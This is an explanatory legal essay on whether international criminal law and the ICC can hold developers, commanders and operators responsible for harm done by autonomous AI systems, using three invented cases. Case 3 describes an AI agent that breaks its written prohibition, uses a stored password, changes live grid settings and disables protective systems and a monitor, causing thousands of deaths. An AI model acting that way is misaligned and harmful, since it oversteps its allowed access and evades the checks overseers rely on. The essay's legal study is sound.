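# Whether international criminal law can reach harm caused by autonomous AI systems and the companies that build them

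## International criminal law and the kinds of AI harm at issue

International criminal law allows courts to try and imprison individuals for four grave crimes, known as the core crimes: genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes and the crime of aggression. The main court that applies it is the International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague, created by a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute. The treaty's drafters had soldiers, politicians and militia leaders in mind. Companies now build AI systems that pick military targets, sort populations and run other firms' computer networks, sometimes without anyone approving the individual steps. When such a system contributes to mass death or persecution, it is unclear whom an international prosecutor could charge, or with what crime.

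### States, individuals and ordinary crime

Most international law binds states. If one state's army unlawfully shells a hospital across the border, that state owes its neighbour reparation. International criminal law can hold individuals criminally responsible for the same events. *Securing justice for cyber-enabled international crimes* (Wilmshurst, Moynihan and van Benthem, 2026) explains that a state can answer under the general rules of international law while the officials who acted for it face prosecution. Rebels and people acting alone can also commit most of these crimes. Article 27 of the Rome Statute (International Criminal Court, 2021) applies the treaty to heads of state on the same terms as everyone else, and Article 29 rules out any time limit on prosecution.

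The core crimes also differ from ordinary crimes in the source of the prohibition. Fraud, hacking and single murders are crimes under national law. Treaties on cybercrime oblige states to outlaw certain conduct, but prosecutors still charge a national offence. Genocide and war crimes are crimes under international law itself, and Wilmshurst and colleagues point out that they generally existed in earlier treaties and in custom (the settled practice that states accept as binding) before the Rome Statute defined them for the ICC. Somebody who hacks a hospital network during a war breaks a national computer-misuse law and may also commit a war crime. An AI system that empties a million bank accounts does terrible damage, but on those facts alone it is a matter for national police.

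### The courts

The ICC acts only when national courts are unwilling or unable to, a rule that lawyers call complementarity. It had 125 member states in late November 2026, according to The Express Tribune's *Tajikistan becomes fourth country to withdraw from ICC since US diplomatic push* (2026), but seven had begun the year-long process of leaving, including four since the United States launched a campaign in July to "dismantle the court". In December 2025 its judges sentenced Ali Muhammad Ali Abd-Al-Rahman to 20 years in prison on 27 counts of war crimes and crimes against humanity in Darfur, according to Parliamentarians for Global Action, a network of legislators. Abd-Al-Rahman led fighters of the Janjaweed militia, a role very different from a software executive's.

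Earlier tribunals each dealt with one set of events. The Allies tried German and Japanese leaders at Nuremberg and Tokyo after the Second World War, and in the 1990s the UN Security Council set up courts for the former Yugoslavia and for Rwanda. Judges and scholars still draw on these tribunals' rulings about intent and assistance. The Rwanda tribunal also tried people whose part in the killing was running media outlets. Ferdinand Nahimana sat on the steering committee of the radio station RTLM and shared responsibility for its programmes, which called for the extermination of the Tutsi. The tribunal found him guilty of direct and public incitement to commit genocide. States still create special courts. In June 2025 the Council of Europe and Ukraine agreed to establish one for the crime of aggression against Ukraine.

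National courts should handle most prosecutions. Many states have written some or all of the core crimes into their own law and can prosecute them whether or not they have joined the ICC. Their definitions vary. Bangladesh and Ethiopia, for example, extend genocide to the destruction of groups that the international definition omits, such as political groups, while the United States ties its war crimes statute more closely to the gravest breaches of the Geneva Conventions.

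### The four crimes and what a conviction needs

In outline, the Rome Statute defines the crimes like this:

- Genocide is killing, seriously harming or otherwise attacking members of a national, ethnical, racial or religious group with the intent to destroy that group, in whole or in part.
- A crime against humanity is an act such as murder, torture, imprisonment or persecution that a person commits as part of a widespread or systematic attack on a civilian population, knowing of the attack.
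- A war crime is a serious violation of the laws of war, such as intentionally attacking civilians, that a person commits in connection with an armed conflict.
- The crime of aggression is the planning or launching, by someone who controls or directs a state's political or military action, of an act of force that manifestly violates the UN Charter.

None of these definitions depends on a particular technology, and Wilmshurst and colleagues see no reason why the law should not cover computers as it covers guns. Only war crimes require an armed conflict. Other conditions, such as the "widespread or systematic attack", strongly affect which harms qualify.

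For a conviction, the prosecutor must prove a prohibited act, a mental element and a mode of liability. Wilmshurst and colleagues give an example in which all three are easy to find. During an armed conflict, somebody deliberately uses ransomware (software that locks a victim's files) to shut hospital staff out of their systems and stop emergency care. The prohibited act is an attack on civilians or civilian objects. The mental element, or mens rea, is the attacker's state of mind, which for most crimes at the ICC means "intent and knowledge" under Article 30. Here the attacker meant to hit the hospital. But malicious software can spread beyond its intended targets. The NotPetya attack seems to have been aimed at Ukrainian banks, airports and energy companies, and it spread to more than 2,300 organisations in over 100 countries. A hospital disabled by that kind of spread would suffer the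 same harm, but the attacker's state of mind towards it would be different.

The mode of liability is the way in which the accused took part in the crime. The person who launched the ransomware committed the crime directly. An officer who told that person to do it is liable for ordering it. A programmer who knowingly supplied the tool to help with the attack may be liable for aiding and abetting. A military or civilian superior who had control over the attackers but failed to prevent or punish their crimes may be liable under superior responsibility. Article 25(3)(a), which the University of Nottingham's *Individual criminal responsibility* sets out, also covers a person who commits a crime jointly with others or "through another person". Each mode has its own conditions, all of which must be met however great the harm.

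The ICC also cannot try a company, whatever the crime, because Article 25(1) gives it "jurisdiction over natural persons", meaning human beings. A company is a legal person, an entity other than a human being that the law treats as having rights and duties. The drafters debated including companies in 1998 and left them out. The Court can still try the people inside a company. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor's *International Criminal Court explains how it will investigate and prosecute* (2025) presents a policy under which prosecutors undertake to investigate crimes equally whether or not they arise from commercial activity. They may also contact a company or an employee directly to put them on notice of their alleged involvement. An executive who had read such a letter could find it hard to plead ignorance later.

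Article 25(1) also excludes AI systems, so prosecutors must look for a responsible human being. A minority of scholars would punish sufficiently autonomous machines, but Coco (2026) reports in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* that most reject the idea. Every existing mode of liability requires a mental element, which AI as usually conceived lacks, and it is unclear what punishing a machine would involve.

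### Who stands behind an autonomous system

An autonomous AI system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Much military AI is not autonomous in this sense. Wilmshurst and colleagues distinguish autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention, from decision-support systems, which give information or recommendations to a person who decides. The same software can be decision support when an officer must confirm every strike and autonomous when the officer switches that step off.

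Even when an AI system acts autonomously, people are involved at many points. Somebody trained it, somebody gave it a task and access to a weapon or a network, and somebody could usually have stopped it. But nobody considered and approved the particular action, which is a problem because criminal lawyers normally look for intent in that decision.

The people and organisations behind an AI system mostly fall into four roles. The developer designs, trains and tests the system. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models are called frontier developers, and their researchers, safety staff, sales teams and executives may each know different things. The deployer is the organisation that puts the system to use and decides what it may access or act on. The operator is the person who gives it a task or monitors it. The commander, or the manager in a civilian organisation, has authority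 over the operator and sets the rules. Roles can overlap, as when a developer runs its own system for a customer.

Coco describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to an AI system's behaviour that it is hard to identify one who is responsible for a crime, especially if the system did something none of them expected. Training on vast and varied data adds influences that no single person knows or controls.

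The American air strike that hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows how knowledge is spread along such a chain. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a UN mission that reported 157 deaths and saw grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, Palantir's AI-enabled targeting platform, had recommended the site as a target. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision. In late October the Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

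The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), summarising American press reports, says the school's site had once been a military facility, but commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. It says American analysts noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database, so the people choosing targets years later did not have the information. Some staff at Central Command, which directed the operation, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir's spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for spotting gaps in it.

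### Three cases

The three cases below are invented. Cases 1 and 2 resemble two scenarios in Coco's article. In one, a general deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for combatants. In the other, an intelligence officer oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. In Cases 1 and 2, more people know what the system does than in Coco's scenarios, and some of them work for the developer. Case 3 involves neither war nor persecution.

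#### Case 1: the school

Two states are at war. The attacking state's air force uses a targeting system from a private developer in the same country. The system labels buildings in satellite and drone images, scores them, and launches an armed drone at any building that scores above a threshold the air commander has set. On the tenth day it labels a school as a barracks and strikes it during lessons, killing 140 pupils and teachers. The building had been a barracks until four years earlier. The school is in an ICC member state, but the attacking state is not a member.

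Seven months before the war, the developer's engineers found that the system mislabelled about 3% of civilian buildings that had once had a military use. They put the figure in an annex to a test report they sent to the defence ministry, where a procurement official filed it. The commander never saw the annex, but did know that the system had twice marked civilian buildings as military in the first week. Staff caught both errors because an officer still had to approve every launch. On day eight the commander dropped that requirement to speed up the campaign, after the developer's liaison engineer said that a software update had made such mistakes rare. The engineer had seen no test of the update on converted buildings. The operator on duty on day ten could cancel a launch within thirty seconds, but was watching eleven launches at once and did not open the school's entry. Nobody involved wanted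 to hit a school or knew that this building was one.

#### Case 2: the list

A frontier developer headquartered in an ICC member state sells access to a general-purpose model to the interior ministry of a non-member state. The contract, signed in January, is for "document processing and public safety". In March the ministry asks for help combining residence records, phone locations and camera footage to estimate who belongs to a religious minority. Two of the developer's engineers adapt the model to do this. The ministry gives the purpose as counter-extremism, but one engineer writes to a colleague that it looks like a list of believers.

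In April police begin detaining people on the list without charge. In June a human rights organisation publishes testimony from former detainees and names the developer. The developer's head of policy tells the chief executive in a memo that the report is credible. The chief executive, a national of the member state, asks the ministry for an explanation and receives a denial. In July the chief executive renews the contract, and the engineers keep maintaining the system. By December the police hold 30,000 people. The ministry had planned the detentions before it bought the model and could have compiled a list by hand, but more slowly and with many more gaps. The company wants the revenue from the contract, and nobody there wants the minority detained.

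#### Case 3: the blackout

In peacetime, a frontier developer in a state outside the ICC sells an AI agent, a system that plans and carries out long tasks on a computer by itself. An electricity company in an ICC member state uses it to move old control-room software to new machines. The written instructions forbid changing live grid settings. When the live settings block the task, the agent finds an engineer's stored password, changes the settings, and disables the protective systems that would have reversed the change. In midwinter, the grid fails across three countries, two of them ICC members. Power stays off for eleven days and about 6,000 people die, many of them hospital patients or elderly people without heating.

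Four months before the release, the developer's safety team had run the agent through 1,000 simulated tasks. It broke an explicit prohibition in 14 of them, and in two of those it switched off a monitoring tool. The head of the team wrote to the chief executive that a serious accident at some customer was a real possibility, though not the most likely outcome, and asked for a two-month delay. The chief executive read the memo and released the agent on schedule with an added monitor. Customers received a document that mentioned "occasional instruction-following errors". An engineer at the electricity company, in a hurry, gave the agent wider access than the developer's guide recommended. The monitor sent an alert forty minutes before the grid failed, and nobody on the shift read it. No one at either company wanted harm or had specifically foreseen a blackout.

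## Four answers to whether the law can reach AI developers

Lawyers and philosophers disagree about whether anyone in the three cases could or should face an international court. Some think existing law already reaches the guilty, because murder is a crime whatever tool the killer uses. Others see a responsibility gap, in which an AI system can do serious harm while no person meets the conditions for blame. Of those who accept the gap, some want to widen the law until someone can be held responsible, while others would leave most of this harm to civil courts, regulators and the rules that bind states. People often hold more than one of these views. Wilmshurst and colleagues defend existing law for most purposes, accept that much of the gap exists, and give the main argument against closing it by convicting people without fault.

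### Existing law is enough

The ICC's prosecutors hold this view, and theirs matters most because they decide whom the Court charges. Their *Draft Policy on Cyber-Enabled Crimes under the Rome Statute*, released for consultation in March 2025, counts AI as one kind of "cyber" activity and calls the Statute "technology-neutral in the terms in which it is written". Most of the Statute's definitions of crimes specify an act and a result, though a few of its war crimes specify a weapon, such as poison.

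Any such reading must comply with the principle of legality, under which courts may punish only what was already a crime and may not extend crimes by analogy. The prosecutors think ordinary interpretation stays within that rule. They cite a partly dissenting opinion from 2006 by Judge Mohamed Shahabuddeen of the Yugoslavia tribunal, who wrote that a law need only be "reasonably capable of applying" to the facts, even if no court has applied it to similar facts. The Rwanda tribunal, for example, convicted Nahimana without needing a special crime of incitement by radio.

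Autonomy is also less of an obstacle to criminal responsibility when somebody sets the machine up to do harm. Coco imagines a cyberwarfare specialist who poisons the data behind an enemy's targeting system so that it mistakes hospitals for military targets. The enemy's own weapons then carry out the strikes, and the soldiers who deployed them don't know why. The specialist intended this and is plainly the culprit. In another scenario, an engineer at an intelligence agency builds a social media algorithm to promote posts that incite violence against a minority, knowing that persecution will follow. Coco calls both of these crimes committed "with" AI. A UN group of government experts on autonomous weapons took a similar view in 2019, advising that humans must keep responsibility for the use of weapons because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

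On this view, the law can reach a company's staff as helpers. In *AI-Based Autonomous Weapons and Individual Criminal Responsibility*, Hassan and Osman conclude that the Rome Statute "provides a solution" for autonomous weapons through Article 25(3)(c), which covers people who provide the means for a crime. The prosecutors' draft gives the example of cyber operators who use electronic surveillance to find victims for a military unit that is killing civilians. The engineers in Case 2 do something similar for a ministry that is detaining people.

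The prosecutors published the final policy on 3 December 2025. GMA Network's *ICC prosecutor launches policy on probing cyber crimes* quotes their statement that they are ready to prosecute "both the perpetrators and the facilitators". The final text has a section on crimes committed in the course of business, a heading the draft lacked. The ICC Office of the Prosecutor may put a company on notice, prompt it to hold an internal inquiry, or warn it of the legal and financial risks to encourage it to stop working with suspected criminals. Prosecutors may also try to ensure that a company holding the proceeds or tools of a crime cannot later claim to be an innocent third party when a court moves to seize them. In Case 2, a letter of that kind sent in June would have reached the chief executive before the contract renewal.

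Harm that nobody intended is harder to address. The prosecutors dealt with it only in paragraph 87 of the draft, which placed AI on a spectrum from "a mere tool" for committing crimes to a possible future system that surpasses human cognition and attains "a level of sentience, even personhood". In between are autonomous tools whose effects the designers and users neither intended nor foresaw. The Office said it could "only note" that the same principles would apply to these tools as in any other case, including the need to prove a mental element. It identified Article 30, on intent and knowledge, and Article 32, on mistakes of fact and law, as especially relevant.

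Article 32 may well help defendants more than prosecutors. It excuses an accused person if a mistake of fact meant that they lacked the state of mind the crime requires. In Case 1, a defence lawyer would start with the commander's belief that the system was striking military buildings.

A working group of the ICCBA, the bar association for lawyers at the Court, criticised paragraph 87 for not dealing sufficiently with semi-autonomous or opaque systems, and asked for an explanation of how the modes of liability would apply to them. Urs (2025) summarises two academic objections in *Introduction to the Symposium on the ICC Office of the Prosecutor*. Christine Carpenter thinks the catch-all approach misses cases in which the use of AI leaves a gap in human responsibility. Kenneth Chan Yoon Onn accepts that technology-neutral language keeps the Court from becoming obsolete, but warns that without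 more explanation this language could still extend the crimes by analogy.

The final policy keeps the technology-neutral reading. It creates no new crimes and does not widen the Court's jurisdiction, according to CADE Project's *International Criminal Court issues policy clarifying treatment of cyber-enabled crimes*. The American Society of International Law (ASIL) reports that the policy recognises a need to understand how autonomous AI systems affect responsibility, which suggests the question was still open.

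Defenders of existing law argue that someone who deliberately releases an unpredictable system that cannot tell civilians from soldiers may, by doing so, intend to attack civilians. The prosecutors' draft applies this argument to a destructive computer worm that spreads indiscriminately. The same reasoning might apply to a general who launches an autonomous weapon knowing that it fires at anyone it sees. It is much less useful against a developer who has tested a system and has some reason to believe that it usually works.

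No court has tested any of this. The CADE Project knows of no public ICC case that centres on cyber-enabled crime. More than 100 states have published or joined statements on international law in cyberspace, but Wilmshurst and colleagues found only one, Austria, that had mentioned international criminal law. The prosecutors' reading is persuasive as applied to people who deliberately use AI to commit crimes. For everyone else, it mostly amounts to a promise to apply the usual test, and the critics object that almost nobody would be found liable under that test.

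### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the gap in a 2004 article about machines that learn. Matthias argued that a manufacturer cannot predict what such a machine will do after it has learned from experience, so blaming the manufacturer for the machine's behaviour seems unfair.

Robert Sparrow, another philosopher, used this kind of worry to argue against autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He started from the premise that people may fight justly only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths, then considered who that could be. The programmers may have warned buyers that the weapon sometimes picks the wrong target, in which case those who use it accept the risk. And the more the weapon decides for itself, the less its decisions can be attributed to the programmers. Blaming the commander for the weapon's choice is also unfair, because the commander's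 order did not settle what it would do. Punishing the machine is pointless because it cannot suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unethical.

Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic made the legal version of the argument in *Mind the Gap* (2015). They accepted that a court could convict someone who used an autonomous weapon intending to commit a crime. But if the weapon did something unforeseen, they expected operators, commanders, programmers and manufacturers all to escape conviction. They also doubted that victims would win compensation, partly because the law often shields armed forces and their contractors from lawsuits. They called for a ban on the weapons.

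Coco distinguishes crimes committed with AI from crimes committed "by" AI, in which a system acts autonomously and unpredictably. Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch's *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019) uses the term "hard AI crime" for a case in which, as Coco explains it, nobody can trace criminal responsibility to a person's wrongful act. This can happen because no human acted with criminal intent, or because the system's behaviour cannot be attributed to any one individual. Opacity makes both problems worse. If engineers cannot explain why a system chose a target, a prosecutor will struggle to show that anyone foresaw the choice.

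Wilmshurst and colleagues, although confident in technology-neutral law, reach a similar result in one of their own examples. An operator uses an AI program to identify military computer networks and has little time to review the list before approving an attack. The operator cannot check how the program reached its conclusions, and the attack hits a civilian network. They think a conviction for attacking civilian objects is unlikely because the operator neither intended nor foresaw that outcome. They also note that if a system started an action by itself, it would be unclear whether there had been an "attack" in the legal sense, since nobody deliberately carried one out. Without an attack, the prosecutor would lack the prohibited act as well as the mental element.

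*AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a Russian drone that killed three civilians in Ukraine in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a filling station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to a human operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks, "Who intended those deaths?" and points out that the operators chose a category of target, not a victim. When jamming cuts a drone off, only the decisions made before launch can be judged, and it may be impossible to establish afterwards what the drone detected.

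The target complicates this example. A filling station is ordinarily a civilian object, so whoever chose it may have intended an unlawful attack before the drone took off. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also acknowledges the opposing argument that operators who deploy a system remain responsible for whatever follows. But the difficulty would remain if the target were clearly lawful. Article 30 concerns a person's state of mind towards a particular crime, and a commander who sends out a weapon that kills unobserved and in an unforeseeable way probably will not be prosecuted.

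A sceptic can reply that human soldiers also kill civilians through honest mistakes, and that nobody calls it an accountability gap when they go unpunished. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025), a reply to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, rejects the underlying comparison between humans and autonomous weapons systems (AWS). In practice people and machines work on targeting together, and a wrong strike is likely to come from linked errors by both. The article therefore treats accountability as a problem for the entire "socio-technical system" of people, software and procedures. Minab, where an outdated record and an AI recommendation may both have preceded a human decision, fits that description better than Sparrow's lone killer robot.

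It also shows that people use "gap" for two different situations. In one, everyone takes proper care and a machine does something nobody could have expected, so it is far from obvious that anyone deserves punishment. In the other, which is more common, several people behave badly but none badly enough to be convicted, as in Cases 1 and 3. The commander and the liaison engineer in Case 1 and the chief executive in Case 3 all bear some blame in the everyday sense, however international law treats them.

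### Widening the law

Castellanos-Jankiewicz wants rules that reach "beyond individual human intent". That could mean lowering the standard of fault, adapting existing doctrines, or making companies liable.

Lowering the standard of fault would mean convicting people for recklessness, which is knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk of harm without being sure that the harm will follow. The standard could be lowered further to negligence, the failure to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed, or even to strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. The memo that the chief executive read in Case 3 is poor evidence of intent to kill but much better evidence of recklessness. Supporters can point out that recklessness is not new to international law. Wilmshurst and colleagues note that the Yugoslavia tribunal accepted it for the war crime of attacking civilians,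 and that national legal systems can set mental elements lower than intent. Supporters think a person who knowingly risks thousands of lives to meet a release date has done something seriously wrong, and they see no reason why the law should consider only whether that person intended the deaths.

Judges could adapt existing doctrines, for example by extending commanders' duty to control their subordinates to cover the machines they deploy. This is attractive because it might not require states to amend a treaty, but it raises Chan's worry for the same reason. If judges decide that a "subordinate" can be software, a commander could fairly complain that nobody reading the Rome Statute in 1998, or in 2026, would have expected it.

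Companies are the remaining target. In Case 1 the developer's test engineers knew about the 3% error rate, and its liaison engineer gave the assurance that led the commander to stop checking launches. A court that looks at them one by one may find no single person who both knew the danger and caused the strike, but the company as a whole had the information and gave bad advice anyway. Companies also control much of what their systems may do. Contrario ICL's blog post *Code of War* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI, which responded to a public backlash by ruling out the use of its systems in autonomous weapons or as a direct aid to choosing whom to kill. *Code of War* concludes that firms can revise such limits on AI-enabled force, so the limits depend more on corporate choices than on stable law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz complains that the government experts' latest text on autonomous weapons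 assigns no responsibility to the technology companies, which guard their commercial secrets fiercely.

Swart (2023) goes further in *Constructing "Electronic Liability" for International Crimes*, arguing that holding programmers liable is not enough and that the law should find a way to hold the machines themselves liable. Most scholars reject this, and even convicting the agent in Case 3 would leave the chief executive who released it unpunished.

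These proposals solve different problems, though their supporters do not always make this clear. A recklessness standard helps when one person knew the risk, as in Case 3. It does little when ten people each knew only part of the risk, which is the problem corporate liability addresses. Neither proposal changes what counts as a war crime or a crime against humanity.

### Leaving the work to other law

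The last group starts from the meaning of an international conviction, which classes someone with the people who organised massacres. Wilmshurst and colleagues think the gravity of the label "international crime" weighs against lowering the standard to liability without fault. Even if releasing the agent in Case 3 was disgraceful, the category would mean less if a court put the chief executive in it alongside Abd-Al-Rahman, and other defendants would soon point this out.

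Their argument against liability without fault does not apply to recklessness, which is a kind of fault. Reserving the label for intentional crimes requires a further reason, usually that choosing to kill is worse than recklessly risking lives. Many people share that intuition, but it is less clear how much weight it should carry when a defendant recklessly risked 6,000 lives.

The ICC can admit only cases of sufficient gravity, and its prosecutors say in the draft policy that they also compare potential cases when deciding how to use limited resources. A wider law would not give them more investigators, so they would still have to choose, and they would probably pursue a case against a militia leader before one over a software release.

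Other areas of law apply different tests, which can often be easier to resolve. Coco notes in a footnote that the laws of war and human rights law may use different standards of fault or be "better suited to addressing collective or systemic harms". The laws of war require armed forces to verify their targets, and a state whose army fails to do so can owe reparation without anyone having to prove that a particular officer had a guilty mind. International Law Blog's *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* (2026) links AI to a trend towards judging cyber operations by their consequences, because an opaque system makes it hard to reconstruct what anyone intended. In Case 3, a regulator could take the agent off the market within days, and the victims' families could sue both companies for money, which a prison sentence would not provide.

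This argument is good for Case 3 but much weaker for Case 2, because leaving a harm to other law works only if that law exists and somebody can enforce it. In Case 2, the state that owes reparation runs the detention camps. The former detainees will not get a fair hearing in its courts, and the developer's home state may have no law that fits. *Mind the Gap* makes a similar point about weapons when it describes the obstacles to civil suits.

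The ban that Human Rights Watch wanted would also, in a sense, rely on law other than international criminal law. Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross has called for a prohibition on unpredictable autonomous weapons. Such a treaty would bind states before anyone died. It could also make later prosecutions easier, since an officer who fielded a banned weapon would have trouble arguing that everything had seemed in order.

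### Where the answers part

The legal arguments rest on a disagreement about whether the law has failed when a harm has no culprit. Sparrow treats the lack of a culprit as a reason not to use the weapon. Someone who would leave the matter to civil courts may consider an acquittal the right result, as long as the victims are compensated.

The more technical disagreements start with the mental state that Article 30 requires. Defenders and critics of existing law disagree about whom the article covers, and known error rates make this harder to settle. Suppose the system in Case 1 examines 200 civilian buildings that once had a military use. Someone who knows that its error rate is 3% can expect it to mislabel about six of them, but can't say which. The 1998 drafters had little reason to consider whether that person "knows" that the system will strike a civilian building.

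The question of how far one person is liable for another's acts matters most in Case 2, where the ministry's officials intended the detentions. Defenders of existing law say that the developer's staff can be liable as helpers. That depends on whether a helper need only know what the ministry is doing or must also want it done. There is a parallel dispute over whether a commander's duty to control soldiers has any counterpart for machines.

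The answers also differ on how to treat companies. People who think existing law suffices are content to try executives and engineers individually, and those who favour other areas of law prefer fines and damages in national courts. Only those who want to widen the law need an international court, or a national court trying international crimes, to put the company itself on trial.

Jurisdiction is a problem for all four answers, because even a perfect definition of fault is no help if no court can try the defendant. The attacking state in Case 1, the persecuting state in Case 2 and the developer's home state in Case 3 are all outside the ICC. The prosecutors believe that the Court's jurisdictional rules can apply to crimes committed through computers, but Chan has cautioned against reading those rules too broadly.

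Finally, the four groups disagree about which harms belong in international criminal law, and this matters most for Case 3. The blackout happened in peacetime, so it cannot be a war crime, and it is hard to call the actions of an agent trying to finish a software migration an "attack" on a civilian population. Lowering the standard of fault would not change that. Anyone who wants an international court to hear the case has to show that the 6,000 deaths fall under one of the four existing crimes or persuade states to create a fifth.

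## Whether harm done by AI systems is an international crime at all

Killing 6,000 people is not automatically an international crime. Each of the four core crimes requires more than harm. War crimes require a link to an armed conflict, crimes against humanity require an attack on a civilian population, genocide requires an intent to destroy a group, and aggression requires a leader who turns a state's armed force against another state. An AI system can do enormous damage when none of these is present.

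### War crimes and the link to a conflict

According to the draft policy of the ICC Office of the Prosecutor, which quotes an earlier ruling, an act is a war crime only if an armed conflict "played a substantial part" in the perpetrator's ability or decision to commit it, in its purpose, or in how it happened. The perpetrator need not have meant to help either side. About the conflict, the ICC's *Elements of Crimes* (2000), which helps judges apply the Statute's definitions, requires only that the perpetrator was aware of the facts that show it exists.

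Case 1 easily meets this condition, since the air force was using the targeting system to fight the war. Case 2 does not, because the persecuting state is at peace. If its police were rounding up the same people in territory it had occupied, the detentions might be the war crime of unlawful confinement.

Case 3 would fail even if one of the three countries had been at war that winter, because neither the electricity company's software replacement nor the agent's attempt to finish it had anything to do with the fighting. Wilmshurst and colleagues report that the prosecutors' final policy accepts that an armed conflict can begin with a cyber operation. That does not help here, since the agent was working for an electricity company and no state or armed group was fighting anyone.

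### A strike that nobody ordered

Several war crimes, including the ones that fit Case 1 best, also require an "attack", which the laws of war define as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". After years of discussion about how that definition applies to computers, some governments now judge a cyber operation by its effects, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). On this approach, an operation that kills people or damages property is violent. The ICRC gives the example of intensive-care patients who die because a cyber attack on the electricity network cut off their hospital's power. States still disagree about operations that disable a system without physical damage, and the prosecutors' draft took no position on operations that could not lead to death, injury or damage.

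If violent effects are enough to make something an attack, an autonomous weapon that destroys a school on its own initiative has carried out an attack. But a missile that falls off its rack and kills bystanders also has violent effects, and few people would call that an attack. The phrase "against the adversary" suggests that one party must be fighting another. The ICRC also refers to operations "expected" to cause harm, and some states refer to "reasonably expected" effects, which suggests that a person must be in a position to expect them. Wilmshurst and colleagues leave open whether a strike that a system starts by itself counts as an attack.

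The Office of the Prosecutor's draft notes that the crimes of directing attacks against civilians or civilian objects are complete at launch, whether or not the attack hurts anyone. An officer who sends out an autonomous weapon with a list of target types has launched it at that point, even if the software picks the building an hour later. An army that lays a minefield likewise uses violence without choosing who will step on a mine. In Case 1 the commander set the score threshold, put armed drones in the air and removed the approval step. The strike on the school is therefore an attack on either reading. The building had stopped being a barracks four years earlier. The hard question is what the commander and the others knew and intended.

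Suppose instead that officers had set the system only to recommend targets, and a software fault made it launch a drone anyway, without anyone deciding to use force. Judged by its effects, the launch is still an attack, but it looks much more like an accident with a weapon. For a criminal court, whether it was an attack may matter less than it seems, because the Statute punishes "intentionally directing" an attack and nobody directed this one. The question matters more for the state, whose duties to verify targets and take precautions apply when it attacks.

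Other war crimes do not require proof of an attack. Wilful killing, for example, requires that the perpetrator caused the death of someone the Geneva Conventions protect, generally a person in the enemy's hands, such as a prisoner. A prosecutor could charge this crime if an autonomous guard system shot prisoners of war in their camp, but would still have to find a person who had the necessary intent.

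### Genocide and aggression

Wilmshurst and colleagues explain that genocide requires intent to destroy a protected group physically or biologically, not to assimilate it, and that the perpetrator must target the victims because they belong to the group. The number of dead need not be large. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* also requires that the conduct either fit "a manifest pattern of similar conduct" against the group or be capable of destroying the group by itself. Someone acting alone who used AI to develop a weapon against an ethnic group could meet the second condition. If a laboratory released the same weapon by accident, that would not be genocide, however many members of the group died.

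An AI system might also single out a group when nobody wants it to. For example, software that decides which patients get hospital beds might turn away members of a minority because of flaws in its training data, and some of them might die. This would be fatal discrimination, but nobody would have intended to destroy the minority. If the health ministry learned of the deaths and kept the software running because it wanted the minority to die out, the officials would have that intent. A court can infer intent from circumstances, and the ministry's statistics could be strong evidence.

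Genocide is the wrong charge in Case 2 on the current facts. The religious minority is a protected group, but the ministry is imprisoning its members, and imprisonment is not one of the five acts that can constitute genocide. Conditions in the camps could change this conclusion, for instance if officials deliberately withheld food.

Only people who control or direct a state's action can commit the crime of aggression, and the act must be a manifest violation of the UN Charter by its character, gravity and scale. The ICC has not yet prosecuted anyone for it. The Office of the Prosecutor's draft focuses on an operation's effects rather than the technology used, so a cyber operation could qualify. A private group's operation counts only if the law attributes it to a state.

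The chief executive of an AI company does not normally direct an army, even one that would struggle to fight without the company's software. Whether the war in Case 1 is a crime of aggression depends on why the attacking state went to war, and the strike on the school has little bearing on that. In Case 3 the agent damaged the grids of three countries, but no state used force against another. If a military AI system fired across a border and no leader had planned or ordered it, prosecutors would have trouble naming anyone who planned, prepared, initiated or executed an act of aggression.

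### Crimes against humanity

Crimes against humanity are the best candidate for Cases 2 and 3 because they can occur in peacetime and against any civilian population. The attack on civilians must be widespread or systematic, and Article 7(2)(a) of the Rome Statute also requires that it follow or further "a State or organizational policy to commit such attack".

Article 7 uses "attack" differently from the laws of war. It means a campaign, with or without weapons, in which people repeatedly commit acts the article lists, such as murder, extermination, imprisonment or persecution. In Case 2, detaining 30,000 people without charge because of their religion is such an attack, and it is widespread and systematic. The interior ministry planned it, so there is a state policy. The developer does not need a policy of its own, because its staff would be answering for their part in the state's crime.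 The Office of the Prosecutor's draft includes mass electronic surveillance in its example of a campaign of persecution. It adds that an operation can qualify even if national law permits it and the software works as designed. In Case 2, the model does what the engineers adapted it to do.

Case 1 is a weaker fit because the air force was trying to hit barracks. A 2010 decision on Kenya required the civilian population to be "the primary object of the attack", not an incidental victim.

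A policy need not be written down. Judges can infer one from propaganda, from repeated and coordinated violence, or from discriminatory laws. The ICC's *Elements of Crimes* requires that the state or organisation "actively promote or encourage" the attack, but a footnote adds that, in exceptional circumstances, it may carry out a policy by deliberately failing to act, if the failure is "consciously aimed at encouraging such attack". A government has such a policy if it withdraws its police from a district so that a militia can burn it down, but not if the police stay in their barracks because they are frightened or badly led. The footnote rules out inferring a policy solely from inaction.

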